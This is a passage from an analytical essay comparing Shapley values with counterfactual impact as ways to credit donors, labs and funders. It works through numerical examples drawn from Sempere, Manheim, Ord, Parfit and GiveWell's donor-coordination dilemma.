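Philosophers knew about this problem long before 2019. Woodard illustrates it with a game in which two players each choose High or Low. They produce 10 if both choose High, 6 if both choose Low and nothing if they differ. In a table of these outcomes, asking what one player should do given the other's choice means comparing outcomes within a single row or column. The 10 and the 6 are diagonal from each other, so both players must change to move between them, and comparing them compares two things the pair could do. Sempere's comparison of 15 with 10 is diagonal in the same way, although he presents it as a choice that each donor makes alone. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, complained that writers on utilitarianism almost never separated two questions. One is whether the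 group is sure to get the best result if everyone does the best they individually can. The other is whether that result is compatible with everyone doing so. For Alice and Bob, the best result is compatible with individual reasoning but not guaranteed by it.

A weaker version of Sempere's argument holds. Alice and Bob can get stuck at 15, like the four stubborn rescuers, and comparing their counterfactual impacts doesn't help them reach 20. Comparing their Shapley values does, because 7.5 is half of 15 and 10 is half of 20. Interchangeable contributors get equal shares of the total, so the plan that gives each of them a larger share also achieves more for the group. This works only while both donors can still choose. If Bob has already paid into the joint project and can't get his money back, comparing Shapley values would still lead Alice to choose her own project, and the total would be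 only 10.

Under Regan's remedy, each person first finds out who else is willing and able to cooperate, and then does their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. If Bob is willing to cooperate, he and Alice fund separate projects, and if he is set on the joint one, she joins him. This gives the right answer in both situations without dividing the total, but Alice has to know which situation she is in. Hayward, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, also argues that altruists who each follow individual reasons often do worse than they would as a team, and that utilitarians should treat both individual and team reasons as fundamental.

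### Paying last

Donors can also inflate their claims through timing. In Sempere's next example, Alice is certain that Bob will give to the joint project. She waits until he has paid, adds the second $1,000, and credits herself with all 15 units and Bob with none. Sempere notes that this isn't exactly counterfactual impact. Bob's gift was as necessary as hers, so his counterfactual impact is also 15. Alice is crediting each donor with what their gift added when they paid it. Her figures sum to 15, but either donor can raise their own figure by paying later, and if Bob reasons as she does, both wait and the project gets nothing. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5, whoever pays first.

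People can make the same mistake without any selfish motive. Suppose that an Indian government builds expensive vaccination facilities, few people come, and a charity then sends reminders that bring in more. People may be tempted to give the charity all the credit for the extra vaccinations. If the charity had instead been ready to send reminders all along, but had no reason to until the government built the facilities, the credit would seem to belong to the government. The two cases differ only in which party was already in place, and that party's contribution is easy to overlook.

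Sempere gives a similar example with numbers. A state of 10 million people spends $60 million and vaccinates 30% of them, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that raise the rate to 35%. The reminders are useless without the government's programme, so the two parties produce the extra 500,000 vaccinations jointly. Shapley shares split these equally, which gives the charity 250,000 vaccinations and the government 3.25 million in total, whichever acted first.

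Sempere suspected that the Shapley value's most controversial property would be that it ignores the order in which people contribute. One objection is that the order can show who took a risk. A funder who pays for the first half of a project may lose everything if nobody pays for the second, while a funder who pays for the second half knows that the first is already paid for. A Shapley calculation alone credits them equally, so someone who wants to reward the first funder's risk has to add something to it.

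### Partners and rivals

In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a later post that builds on Sempere's, David Manheim argues that treating other people as background also makes altruists worse at cooperating. His example is the claim that a donor has saved a life for $5,000 by buying bed nets. Local partners hand out the nets, health officials collect the data on malaria rates, someone else pays for the distribution, and the families do the work of using them. Manheim thinks the nets are still an excellent purchase when judged by Shapley values. But he objects, much as Wenar does, that donors take too much credit and come to see the people they help as passive recipients.

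Manheim finds the same attitude in the phrase "non-EA money", which effective altruists use for funds outside their movement. They would rather see this money spent on a shared goal, because that leaves more of their own for other things. He also cites a GiveWell analysis of whether its grants were leading two large malaria funders, the Global Fund and the US President's Malaria Initiative, to give less. He objects that this treats the other funders as adversaries when they want the same thing, and says funders with a common goal should sometimes plan their spending together.

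GiveWell's question is still fair, because funging can reduce the good its grants do, whatever anyone's attitude. Manheim's better point, made in reply to readers, is that large funders deal with each other year after year. The others will notice what GiveWell does and adjust, so it is a mistake to calculate as if GiveWell moved last. Several readers answered that this is a reason to estimate counterfactuals more carefully, and doesn't favour Shapley values in particular.

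Manheim names two errors in counterfactual reasoning. Myopia means ignoring what would have happened anyway, like someone who pushes paramedics aside to give CPR and injures the patient's spine. Hyperopia means focusing so much on what others would have done that one misses the value of what everyone is doing together. His example of hyperopia is the Covid-19 vaccines from Oxford–AstraZeneca, Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna, all authorised in December 2020. If any one of them had not existed, the other two would still have been available, so each seems to have made little difference, although Manheim puts the value of a vaccine in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He concedes that calculus is a cleaner example, because the world could use a third vaccine's extra manufacturing capacity.

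Judging the teams in advance doesn't solve the problem, in his view. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that a particular team is the only one to succeed is 12.5%. These chances add up to 37.5% across the three teams, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. If a vaccine were worth only three times the cost of an attempt, each team would value its attempt at 0.375 times its cost, and nobody would try.

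One reader replied that the 12.5% is correct only for a team that knows the other two will try, and all three teams cannot be in that position if the figure makes all three withdraw. The reader then gave an example in which success is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2:

| Teams that try | Chance of success | Expected value | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
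| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The best plan is for one or two teams to try. A third team would add 1 and cost 2, so it would correctly stay out if it reasoned counterfactually. But if all three try, each has a Shapley value of one third of the net value, which is positive. If teams took part whenever their Shapley value was positive, all three would try, and the net value would be 1 instead of 2.

The Shapley value doesn't solve Manheim's own case either. Each team's share of the 87.5% chance is about 29%, so when success is worth three times the cost of an attempt, each team's share is worth about 0.875 of that cost. All three would still withdraw, although a single team trying alone could expect to produce 1.5 times its cost. The reader advised three teams with the same goal to talk to each other and agree on how many will try.

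Manheim eventually told another reader that Shapley values were "the wrong tool" and that he had edited his post accordingly. But he kept his underlying complaint, writing that advising people to model counterfactuals better only tells them to get the correct answer and doesn't explain how they are supposed to cooperate.

### Cost per life under each measure

Sempere also warned that switching to Shapley values makes everyone's work look more expensive. Suppose saving a life takes four parties: the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveWell to research it, the philosopher Peter Singer to popularise giving, and a donor with $5,000. All four are necessary, so the donor's counterfactual impact is one life and the donor's Shapley value is a quarter of a life. The donor's cost per life is therefore $5,000 by counterfactual impact and $20,000 by Shapley value. With a hundred necessary parties, the Shapley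 cost would rise to $500,000 while the counterfactual cost stayed at $5,000.

In general, if $n$ necessary parties each spend $c$ and together save $V$ lives, the cost per life is

$$\frac{c}{V} \text{ by counterfactual impact, and } \frac{c}{V/n} = \frac{nc}{V} \text{ by Shapley value.}$$

Together, the parties spent $nc$. Sempere supposes that each of the four spent $5,000, and argues that saving another life would cost the full $20,000 because someone would have to repeat all four steps.

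That is often untrue of research. If GiveWell's findings and Singer's arguments can persuade and guide the next donor at no extra cost, only the foundation and the donor have to spend again, and the next life costs $10,000. The Shapley price also differs from the total cost when the parties spend different amounts. If the donor spent $5,000 and the others $1,000 each, the life would cost $8,000 in total, but the donor's Shapley price would still be $20,000.

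The vaccination example shows that the two methods can differ by a different factor for each party, even within one project:

| | Spending | Cost per vaccination, counterfactual | Cost per vaccination, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | $60 million | $17.14 | $18.46 |
| Charity | $100,000 | $0.20 | $0.40 |

The charity is far cheaper by either measure. But its price doubles under Shapley, while the government's rises by about 8%, because most of the government's vaccinations didn't depend on the charity. There is therefore no fixed rate for converting between counterfactual and Shapley prices. The Iodine Global Network in Sempere's example has no counterfactual price to convert, because its counterfactual impact is zero.

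A donor who compares one charity's counterfactual price with another's Shapley price may therefore send money to the worse charity. If two equally good charities each depend on three necessary partners and only one switches to Shapley values, it will look four times as expensive as the other. Using counterfactual prices for every charity avoids this error, but Sempere thinks a problem remains when comparing a field that has four necessary parties with one that has a hundred, because the counterfactual price leaves out what the other parties spend.

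One of Manheim's readers ran into the difficulty with the example of the three vaccine teams. In the version where success is worth 8 and an attempt costs 2, each team's Shapley share of the expected value is 7/3, or about 1.17 per unit spent. The reader thought this looked low beside Giving What We Can, which reported at least $6 in donations for every dollar it received, but then noted that the $6 was counterfactual and the Shapley figure would be lower. The reader added that hardly any impact assessments use Shapley values, so it is hard to tell whether 1.17 is good or bad.

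## When the two measures recommend different actions

People use cost per life to choose what to do. In 2019 Sempere claimed that if every agent separately picks the projects that give it the most Shapley value per dollar, the group gets the most value for its money. In an informal proof, he assumes that agents have fixed budgets and can divide them among projects as they like. He first treats each dollar as a separate player. The projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar get their money first, then the next highest, and so on until the money runs out, which maximises the total. Sempere concludes that agents with whole budgets will distribute their money in the same way, because Shapley values don't depend on who arrives first.

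Funding the project with the highest Shapley value first doesn't always do the most good. It is safe if each dollar does the same good regardless of how the others are spent, but then Shapley value and counterfactual impact are equal. Suppose instead that there are two dollars to give. The first dollar given to project A produces 10 and the second adds only 2, while project B produces 5 for every dollar. The best plan is to give one dollar to each project, for a total of 15. But if both dollars go to A, each has a Shapley value of 6, and moving one to B would reduce its value to 5. Choosing the higher Shapley value therefore keeps both dollars in A, for a total of 12.

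Conclusions about single dollars may not carry over to whole budgets. Order indifference means that the shares from a fixed set of contributions are the same whoever came first. It doesn't imply that someone with a thousand dollars will make the same choices as a thousand people with one dollar each. Sempere (2020) acknowledges in *Shapley Values II* that shares also change when one player splits into several.

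### A lab that duplicates another lab's result

The loss is larger when the players are labs. Lab 1 is going to produce a result worth 100. For the same cost, lab 2 can either produce that result independently or do other work worth 30. If lab 2 duplicates the result, each lab has a Shapley value of 50, like Newton and Leibniz, because either could have produced the result alone. If lab 2 does the other work, its Shapley value is 30. A lab that maximises its Shapley value will therefore duplicate, and the world gets 100 instead of 130. Counterfactual impact correctly recommends the other work, because that adds 30 and duplicating adds nothing.

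A third lab with the same options would get 33.3 by joining in, which is still more than 30, so it would duplicate the work too. The world would then get 100 instead of 160. A fourth lab would get only 25, so it would turn to other work.

Replication can be useful. If a second, independent result made people trust the first one more, and that was worth 40, then two labs working on the same problem would produce 140, and lab 2 ought to duplicate. The reason to do so would be the 40 it adds, since lab 2 would have a Shapley value of 50 even if it added nothing.

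Choosing projects by Shapley value draws too many people into work that others could do without them. It also draws too few into work that needs everybody, as in Parfit's Second Rescue Mission.

### What a coalition did and what it could have done

These results depend on how one values a coalition. What its members would produce without the other players can mean two things.

A coalition's *action-based* value is what its members would achieve by taking their actual actions while everyone else did nothing. In the duplication example, which used these values, Lab 2 alone is worth 100 if it duplicates the result and 30 if it does the other work, so its choice changes the value of every coalition it belongs to.

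With *option-based* values, each smaller coalition is worth the best its members could have achieved alone, whatever they actually do. Lab 2 alone is then worth 100 in either case, because it could have produced the result. Only $v(N)$, the value of what everybody actually does, still depends on its choice. Lab 2's share is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[v(N) - 100\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(N),$$

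which is 50 if it duplicates and 65 if it does the other work. A lab that maximises this share does the other work.

The same thing happens with any number of players. In the Shapley formula for player $i$, $v(N)$ appears in only one term, the one where everybody else has already arrived, and that term has a weight of $1/n$. So

$$\phi_i = \frac{v(N)}{n} + c_i,$$

where $c_i$ collects the values of the smaller coalitions, which player $i$'s choice doesn't affect. An action that raises the total by 10 raises $i$'s share by $10/n$, so the action that maximises the share also maximises the total, given what the others do. Counterfactual impact is $v(N)$ minus a figure that $i$'s choice doesn't affect either. The two measures therefore rank $i$'s actions in the same order.

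This is how Sempere answered Parfit in 2020. The philosopher Toby Ord had commented on the 2019 essay that the Shapley value was basically an improved version of the share-of-the-total view, and that at least some of Parfit's arguments applied to it too. Sempere recalculated the rescue missions with what are in effect option-based values. In the First Rescue Mission, any four people can save the hundred miners, and you can save ten others alone. You are equally likely to arrive in any of the five places. If you arrive among the first three, you add the ten people you could save alone. If you arrive fourth, you complete the team and add 100. If you arrive fifth, the other four can already save the miners, so you add 10 if you go elsewhere and nothing if you join them. The five figures sum to 140 if you go elsewhere and 130 if you join, so the averages are 28 and 26.

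| Your choice | Action-based share | Option-based share | Total lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mission, join | 20 | 26 | 100 |
| First mission, go elsewhere | 10 | 28 | 110 |
| Second mission, join | 25 | 62.5 | 100 |
| Second mission, go elsewhere | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In both missions, the action-based shares lead to the mistake Parfit described, while the option-based shares lead to the right choice. The option-based calculation works because it doesn't use the bare share that Parfit criticised. If you go elsewhere in the first mission, every rescuer's share rises by 2, so all five of you prefer that choice.

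The option-based figures are strange as measures of credit, however. In the first mission, you save ten people and get credit for 28. In the second, all four of you stand on the platform, but you get credit for 62.5 lives and the others get 12.5 each, because you could have saved people elsewhere and they couldn't. Lab 2 gets 65 for work worth 30, as much as lab 1 gets for work worth 100, because lab 2 could have produced lab 1's result. Sempere thinks rewarding a strong outside option is part of what makes the method work. That may be right for advice, but few prize committees would want to justify giving the two labs equal credit.

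The weight of $1/n$ also causes trouble if the player makes a sacrifice that the coalition values leave out. Going elsewhere in the first mission saves ten more lives but raises your share by only two. If the journey meant giving up something as valuable as five lives, and you weighed that against your share, you would stay on the platform when you should have gone. To avoid this, $v(N)$ has to include the sacrifice.

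The informal proof fails even with option-based values. Alice and Bob could each produce 10 alone, so each has an option-based share of half the total. If both fund the joint project, each has a share of 7.5. If one of them switched to a separate project, the total would fall to 10 and that person's share to 5. Neither switches, so the world gets 15 instead of the 20 it would get from two separate projects. With action-based values, Alice gets 10 by funding her own project whatever Bob does, and at most 7.5 from the joint one. The same is true for Bob, so both choose separate projects. But lab 2 duplicated lab 1's work because that maximised its action-based share. Under either definition, then, people who each maximise their own share can end up with less than the best total, though for different reasons.

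### Pushing the paramedics aside

Readers of *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* raised similar objections to Manheim's claim that Shapley values fix bad counterfactual reasoning. One reader cited his example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside, and suspected that someone maximising Shapley value might do the same, because the calculation includes a coalition of the bystander alone, in which the bystander saves a life.

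The reader didn't work out the numbers and later allowed that the example might be mistaken. With action-based values it is correct. Suppose that a full recovery is worth 100, that survival with an injured spine is worth 60, and that the paramedics count as one player. If the bystander intervenes, the bystander alone would have achieved 60, the paramedics alone 100, and the two together achieve 60. The bystander's Shapley value is

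$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 60 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (60 - 100) = 10.$$

A bystander who stays out of the way has a Shapley value of zero, while one who intervenes has a positive value, so the measure favours intervening even though this leaves the patient worse off by 40. The same happens whenever injured survival is worth more than half of a full recovery.

With option-based values, the bystander gets 30 for standing aside and 10 for intervening, so the measure correctly recommends standing aside. But 30 is a lot of credit for someone who only watches the paramedics work.

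Action-based shares also led all three vaccine teams to try in the version where success is worth 8 and an attempt costs 2, although one or two attempts would have been better. Option-based values give each team a third of the net value whether or not it tries. Each team gets 0.33 if all three try and 0.67 if one stays out, so any of them would be willing to stay out.

Manheim replied that when people are really cooperating, maximising Shapley values is the best way to maximise what they produce together. The reader who had raised the paramedics asked whether he meant each person's own Shapley value or the sum of everybody's. By the efficiency axiom, the sum is $v(N)$. Someone who wants to maximise $v(N)$ doesn't need to calculate any shares, because $v(N)$ has to be known before the shares can be calculated. If he meant each person's own share, the perverse examples remain. The reader concluded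 that Shapley values were for assigning credit and for decisions that follow from credit, such as funding people on their track record. This argument changed Manheim's mind.

### When others have already decided

Ord made a narrower objection in his comment. He thought the arguments for Shapley values were good when you and the other contributors are deciding together, but bad once the others have committed themselves. He used the example in which Bob has already paid into the joint project, and Alice wrongly funds her own because her share would be 10 instead of 7.5.

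Ord suggested a hybrid that counts as players only the people whose decisions are still "live" and treats everybody else's settled choices as part of the environment, like the weather. Once Bob has paid, Alice is the only player. With one player, the Shapley value equals counterfactual impact, so she compares 15 with 10 and completes the project. A decision can also be settled before anybody has acted on it. If Alice knows that Bob loves the charity and will give to it for family reasons, Ord would have her treat his gift as already made.

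One commenter defended the Shapley value by saying that Ord had misapplied it. The value doesn't depend on the order in which players arrive, but nothing in it requires Alice to pretend that Bob can still take his money back. She should describe the situation as it is. Bob's locked-in payment produces nothing alone, Alice alone can produce 10, and the two together produce 15 if she completes the project and 10 if she doesn't. Her share is then

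$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 15 = 12.5$$

if she completes the project, and 10 if she doesn't. She completes it.

This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it again uses option-based values, since it credits Alice alone with the 10 she could have produced. Ord's practical point also still holds, because Alice has to find out which decisions are settled before she can use the formula. Another commenter defended Manheim's use of Shapley values by noting that they reduce to counterfactual impact when there is only one live agent, so they won't mislead anyone who gets the number of agents right. Someone replied that counterfactual impact won't mislead anyone who gets the probabilities of other people's choices right, and the commenter accepted this.

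In the 2020 essay, Sempere himself takes into account which choices have already been made. In Parfit's Third Rescue Mission, where five people stand on a platform that needs four, he gives each a fifth of the credit if they all saw the need at the same moment. If four saw it first and the fifth then joined them, he gives each of the four a quarter and the fifth nothing. This is sensible, and Ord's hybrid would give the same answer for the fifth person's choice. But it is hard to reconcile with the property Sempere had praised in 2019, that a Shapley value doesn't depend on who comes first.

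Ord's hybrid settles the duplication example if lab 1 has already committed, because lab 2 is then the only player and chooses between adding nothing and adding 30. It doesn't help if both labs are undecided. Suppose each lab can either produce the result worth 100 or do separate work worth 30. With action-based values, each lab does better by producing the result, since it gets 50 instead of 30 if the other lab also produces it, and 100 instead of 30 if the other lab doesn't. Both therefore produce it, for a total of 100, when they could have reached 130 if one had done separate work. Both labs are still deciding, as Ord's rule requires, but maximizing their own shares leads them to the worse total. The hybrid therefore needs option-based values or an agreement between the labs, as well as a list of who is still deciding.

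Another commenter on the 2019 essay suggested treating other people's decisions as live if your choice changes the probabilities of what they will do. This test seems better than asking whether they have already committed themselves. A rival lab that hasn't chosen its next project, but whose choice doesn't depend on yours, is part of your environment, and you should weight its possible choices by their probabilities. A funder that has announced a grant but would withdraw it if it heard about yours is still a player.

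### The same funders next year

Manheim accepted Ord's rule but thought that it left almost nothing settled, because large funders respond to each other from year to year.

Suppose Alice and Bob face their choice every year, and Bob always pays into the joint project first. If Alice always completes it, they produce 15 a year. If she refuses once, Bob's payment is wasted and that year's total is 10. But if Bob then gives up on the joint project, they fund separate projects and produce 20 in every later year. After two years, the totals are both 30. After three, refusing once has produced 50, while completing the joint project every year has produced 45.

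So Manheim is right that an action which looks best this year can be worse over several. But Alice reached that conclusion by making a counterfactual comparison over a longer period, between the future in which she refuses and the one in which she doesn't, including what Bob does next. Her conclusion also depends on how Bob reacts, because if he would keep paying into the joint project regardless, each refusal loses 5 and gains nothing. For a funder deciding whether to fill a gap left by another, the useful evidence is how the other funder has reacted in earlier years.

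### Sempere's appeal to decision theory

Sempere answered Ord differently. He thinks the argument is really about decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, rather than Shapley values. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects, given how things now stand. It treats Bob's payment as fixed, so Alice should complete the project. Sempere prefers a family of newer theories, known as timeless, updateless or functional decision theory. Roughly, these recommend acting on the policy that it would have been best to have, given that other people may have predicted your policy and acted on the prediction.

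Sempere objects that others can exploit Ord's rule. If Bob knows that Alice treats commitments as part of the environment, he can commit $1,000 to a charity he loves for family reasons and so draw in her $1,000, which would have done more good elsewhere. Everyone then has a reason to commit first, and to whatever they like. Sempere says the rule is open to blackmail and encourages commitment races. He admits that he isn't being completely fair, since Ord could have announced beforehand that he wouldn't give in to such tactics.

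The strength of this objection depends on how many donors would anticipate Alice's choice. Suppose Alice never completes joint projects that others have started in this way. Some donors in Bob's position would expect this and fund a separate project, for a total of 20. Others would pay into the joint project anyway, for a total of 10. If a fraction $q$ of donors are of the first kind, Alice's policy produces $20q + 10(1-q)$ on average, compared with 15 if she always completes the project. Refusing is better if $q$ is more than one half. Ord's donor gives for family reasons whatever anyone else does, so $q$ is zero and Alice should help.

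Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many donors would behave differently if they knew Alice's policy. If she can announce her policy in advance, or will meet the same donors again, she should also refuse under causal decision theory when $q$ is high, because her refusal affects what they do later. The theories disagree only when Bob has already paid, Alice will never deal with him or similar donors again, and he paid because he correctly predicted that she would give in. Under causal decision theory, she should then complete the project, since refusing can no longer affect what donors do. Under Sempere's theories, she should refuse even though this loses 5, because a policy of refusing would have been better.

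Those theories also have awkward consequences, as Sempere acknowledges. One appears in the counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin, which comes up tails. It asks you for money and truthfully explains that it would have given you far more if the coin had come up heads, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. A person with the best policy pays and gets nothing. Sempere says he would pay. Alice's refusal has the same structure, since she gives up something now for the sake of a case that didn't occur.

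Sempere proposes that both sides could use the Shapley value and disagree only about who counts as a player. A causal decision theorist would include only people whom she can causally affect. Someone with his views might also include some people who have already made their decisions. But including Bob isn't enough to give the right answer. With Bob as a player and action-based values, Alice compares 7.5 with 10 and refuses whatever $q$ is, even if Bob would have given to the charity regardless. She needs an estimate of $q$, and once she has it she can compare the two policies without calculating anyone's share.

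Decision theory doesn't explain the duplication example either. Lab 1 will produce its result whatever lab 2 does, and it isn't trying to predict or influence lab 2, so all these theories tell lab 2 to do the other work. One commenter who also favoured a newer decision theory suspected that very few people's decisions are linked to ours in a way that would make the theories recommend different actions. If so, the dispute matters to a few large funders who study each other closely, but hardly at all to a researcher choosing a project.

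### Treating a community as one agent

A third position is that people who share a goal and can talk to each other don't have to choose between the measures, because they can treat themselves as a single agent choosing among plans for the whole group. The two labs would then compare a plan worth 100 with one worth 130, and Alice and Bob would compare 15 with 20. With only one player, the two measures can't recommend different plans. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* suggests that the effective altruism movement already solves part of the problem among its own members by viewing itself as a single actor, although Manheim adds in a footnote that the movement really isn't just one thing.

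Once a group has agreed on the best plan, no member has a reason to depart from it, because any change one member could make leads to another plan the group could have chosen, and none of those is better. Each member can then use ordinary counterfactual reasoning, taking the others' parts as given, and it will support their own part. For example, if lab 2 knows that lab 1 is producing the result, it can see that duplicating the work would add nothing. Individual reasoning goes wrong mainly when people have to guess each other's parts, or when they are stuck in a worse plan that no one can improve on by acting alone.

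The same approach helps a donor who controls the whole budget. Suppose two charities are campaigning for better conditions for chickens. Either one alone would help 200,000 birds, and together they would help 600,000, so each has a Shapley value of 300,000. A third charity, working separately, would help 250,000 for the same cost. A donor who can afford two grants should fund the two campaigners, which have the highest Shapley values. A donor who can afford only one should fund the third charity, because a campaigner alone would help only 200,000 birds. One commenter proposed funding the charity with the highest Shapley value first and then recalculating. This works when two charities duplicate each other, because the second one's value drops to zero after the donor funds the first. It fails here if the donor can afford only one grant, because it picks a campaigner, so the donor has to compare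 sets of grants that fit the budget.

Acting as one agent is harder for a group than for a donor. Someone has to propose the plans, and the members have to believe one another's estimates and accept projects that bring them less credit. Manheim notes that people want credit for their own ideas, and that coordination takes effort even when everybody wants to cooperate. One of his readers thought he overestimated how well effective altruists coordinate. The reader who had put those numbers on the three vaccine teams granted that Shapley values might be useful when there are too many people to meet, or when their goals differ. Their use in large groups is plausible, though the shares would be hard to estimate. Ten labs would have to agree on 1,023 coalition values, so if they share a goal, holding a meeting would probably be easier.

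The case for using Shapley values is weaker when people have different goals. As another reader pointed out, a Shapley value is well specified only if everyone agrees on the value they are creating. If two funders disagree about how much a result is worth, there are two versions of $v(N)$ and two sets of shares. Each funder can calculate its own, but neither version determines what they should do together. They would have to negotiate, and how much each could get would depend partly on what it could do without the other.

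Extending the single agent to include everyone would be a mistake. The reader who raised the paramedics gave the example of a charity that gets most of its money and volunteers from outside effective altruism and has little room for more. If effective altruists give to it as though everyone were working from the same plan, the outside supporters may move their support to something much less useful, or even harmful. Effective altruists would then do better to look for work that outsiders neglect. The reader suggested predicting how outsiders will respond and counting the results. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, has done this for money that its charities raise from outside donors, by estimating how much good that money would have done otherwise.

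## Funders who pay for the same research

Large research groups usually have several funders, so what one grant achieves depends on what the other funders would have done with their money. Sempere shows how much this matters by calculating Shapley values and counterfactual impact for the bed-net examples of leverage and funging.

### Leverage and funging

The Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets in both cases. In the leverage case, the Gates Foundation adds $400,000 as a result, and Sempere supposes that it would otherwise have spent this on something half as valuable. In the funging case, DFID, the British government's former aid department, would have bought $500,000 of nets if the Against Malaria Foundation had done nothing, but instead spends the money on something half as valuable. The figures below are in millions of dollars' worth of nets.

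| | Leverage (Gates) | Funging (DFID) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the foundation alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Value of the other funder alone | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Value of both | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| Counterfactual impact, foundation | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual impact, other funder | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Sum of counterfactual impacts | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value, foundation | 1.10 | 0.875 |
| Shapley value, other funder | 0.30 | 0.375 |
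| Sum of Shapley values | 1.40 | 1.25 |

With two players, the pattern comes from the difference between what they produce together and what they would have produced separately:

$$s = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}).$$

Each funder's counterfactual impact is the value it would produce alone plus all of $s$. Its Shapley value is the value it would produce alone plus half of $s$. In the leverage case, $s$ is 0.20, so the two counterfactual impacts add up to 0.20 more than the total value. This is the kind of double counting Savoie complained about. In the funging case, $s$ is −0.25, so they add up to 0.25 less than the total value.

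The sign of $s$ depends on what the other funder would have done with its money. If the Gates Foundation would have spent its $400,000 on something as good as nets, $s$ is zero and the Against Malaria Foundation gets no credit for attracting it. If Gates would have spent it on something twice as good, $s$ is −0.40, and attracting the money did harm. A charity that reports how much money it "leveraged" therefore says little about its impact unless it also says where the money would otherwise have gone.

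Sempere also considers a version in which DFID has no other use for its money, so the total is only 1.00. The foundation's counterfactual impact is 0.50 and DFID's is 0. Their Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.25. DFID gets credit for $250,000 worth of nets although it spent nothing, much as lab B got 10 for being able to do lab A's work.

Counterfactual impact is the right figure to use for a funding decision. Suppose that in the funging case the foundation could have spent its $1 million on something else worth 0.80. It should do so, because its counterfactual impact is only 0.75. DFID would then have bought its nets, for a total of 1.30 instead of 1.25. If the foundation compared 0.80 with its Shapley value of 0.875, it would wrongly stay. Under leverage, using Shapley values can lead to the opposite mistake. If the alternative were worth 1.15, the foundation should stay because its counterfactual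 impact is 1.20, but it would leave if it used its Shapley value of 1.10. It could avoid both mistakes by using option-based values to work out its share under each plan, but it would need the same estimates and get the same answer.

### One grant from two funders

The example of the funder and the two labs changes a good deal if two funders share the grant. In one case, neither lab can work unless both funders pay. In another, either funder would have paid for everything if the other had withdrawn.

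| | One funder | Two funders, both needed | Two funders, either would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact, each funder | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Counterfactual impact, lab A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Counterfactual impact, lab B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of counterfactual impacts | 140 | 240 | 40 |
| Shapley value, each funder | 60 | 38.3 | 21.7 |
| Shapley value, lab A | 30 | 18.3 | 41.7 |
| Shapley value, lab B | 10 | 5 | 15 |
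| Sum of Shapley values | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If both funders are needed, a funder adds value only when the other funder and at least one lab have already arrived. It adds 100 after the other funder and lab A (probability 1/12), 60 after the other funder and lab B (1/12), and 100 after the other funder and both labs (1/4), so its Shapley value is 8.3 + 5 + 25 = 38.3. If either funder is enough, a funder adds value only when it arrives before the other funder and after at least one lab. It adds 100 after lab A alone, 60 after lab B alone and 100 after both labs, each with probability 1/12, so its Shapley value is 21.7.

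The two funders together get 76.7 if both are needed and 43.3 if either could fund the research alone, compared with 60 for a single funder. Labs therefore get more credit when a funder's money is easy to replace. Adding a second funder who could replace the first raises Lab A's share from 30 to 41.7, although Lab A's work and counterfactual impact do not change.

Real co-funders are usually between these two extremes. Let $p$ be the probability that one funder would cover the whole grant if the other withdrew. Each funder's expected counterfactual impact is then $100(1-p)$, and its expected Shapley value is $38.3 - 16.7p$. As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, counterfactual impact falls from 100 to 0, while the Shapley value falls only from 38.3 to 21.7. A funder deciding whether to renew mainly needs to know $p$, and the Shapley value is much less sensitive to it. The four counterfactual claims add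 up to 100 only if $p$ is 0.7.

### GiveWell's dilemma

Estimating $p$ is hard partly because funders have reasons to hide their plans. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes a case from 2014 in which a donor had told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats people for parasitic worms. GiveWell thought the charity should raise at most $6.3 million that season. The donor relied on GiveWell's analysis but had slightly different values, and wanted the charity to raise $8.3 million.

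GiveWell also advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which was about to give the charity $3 million. If GiveWell took the donor's $1 million into account, it would ask other people for $1 million less and the charity would raise $6.3 million. If the donor kept quiet until GiveWell had reached its target and then gave, the charity would raise $7.3 million. The donor spends $1 million either way, but the gift adds to the charity's budget only if they keep quiet.

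GiveWell could gain by waiting too. If Good Ventures held back until the end of December and then filled the remaining gaps, every charity would reach exactly the target GiveWell had set. But another donor's gift to one charity would then only free up Good Ventures' money for the others. GiveWell expected donors to respond by trying to wait for Good Ventures, and thought they might give less and report less of what they gave. *Philanthropic coordination*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a case in which two donors have the same favourite charity but different second choices. Each gives to their second choice, expecting the other to fund the favourite, and the favourite gets nothing.

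GiveWell dealt with its own temptation by having Good Ventures announce its grants before the giving season. It decided not to publish frequent updates on donations, and to post a notice only when a charity was sure to reach its maximum. In the donor's case, it set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between the two outcomes, and the donor's gift added $500,000 to the charity's budget. GiveWell admitted that it was largely improvising.

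Later that month GiveWell turned the compromise into a rule in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma” – part II*. Any donor who disagreed with GiveWell about a charity's maximum could report their gift, and GiveWell would raise its target by half the amount. Donors could still do better by hiding a gift, but only temporarily, because GiveWell's targets take account of all the money a charity receives. GiveWell would eventually learn about the gift and could recommend less the next year.

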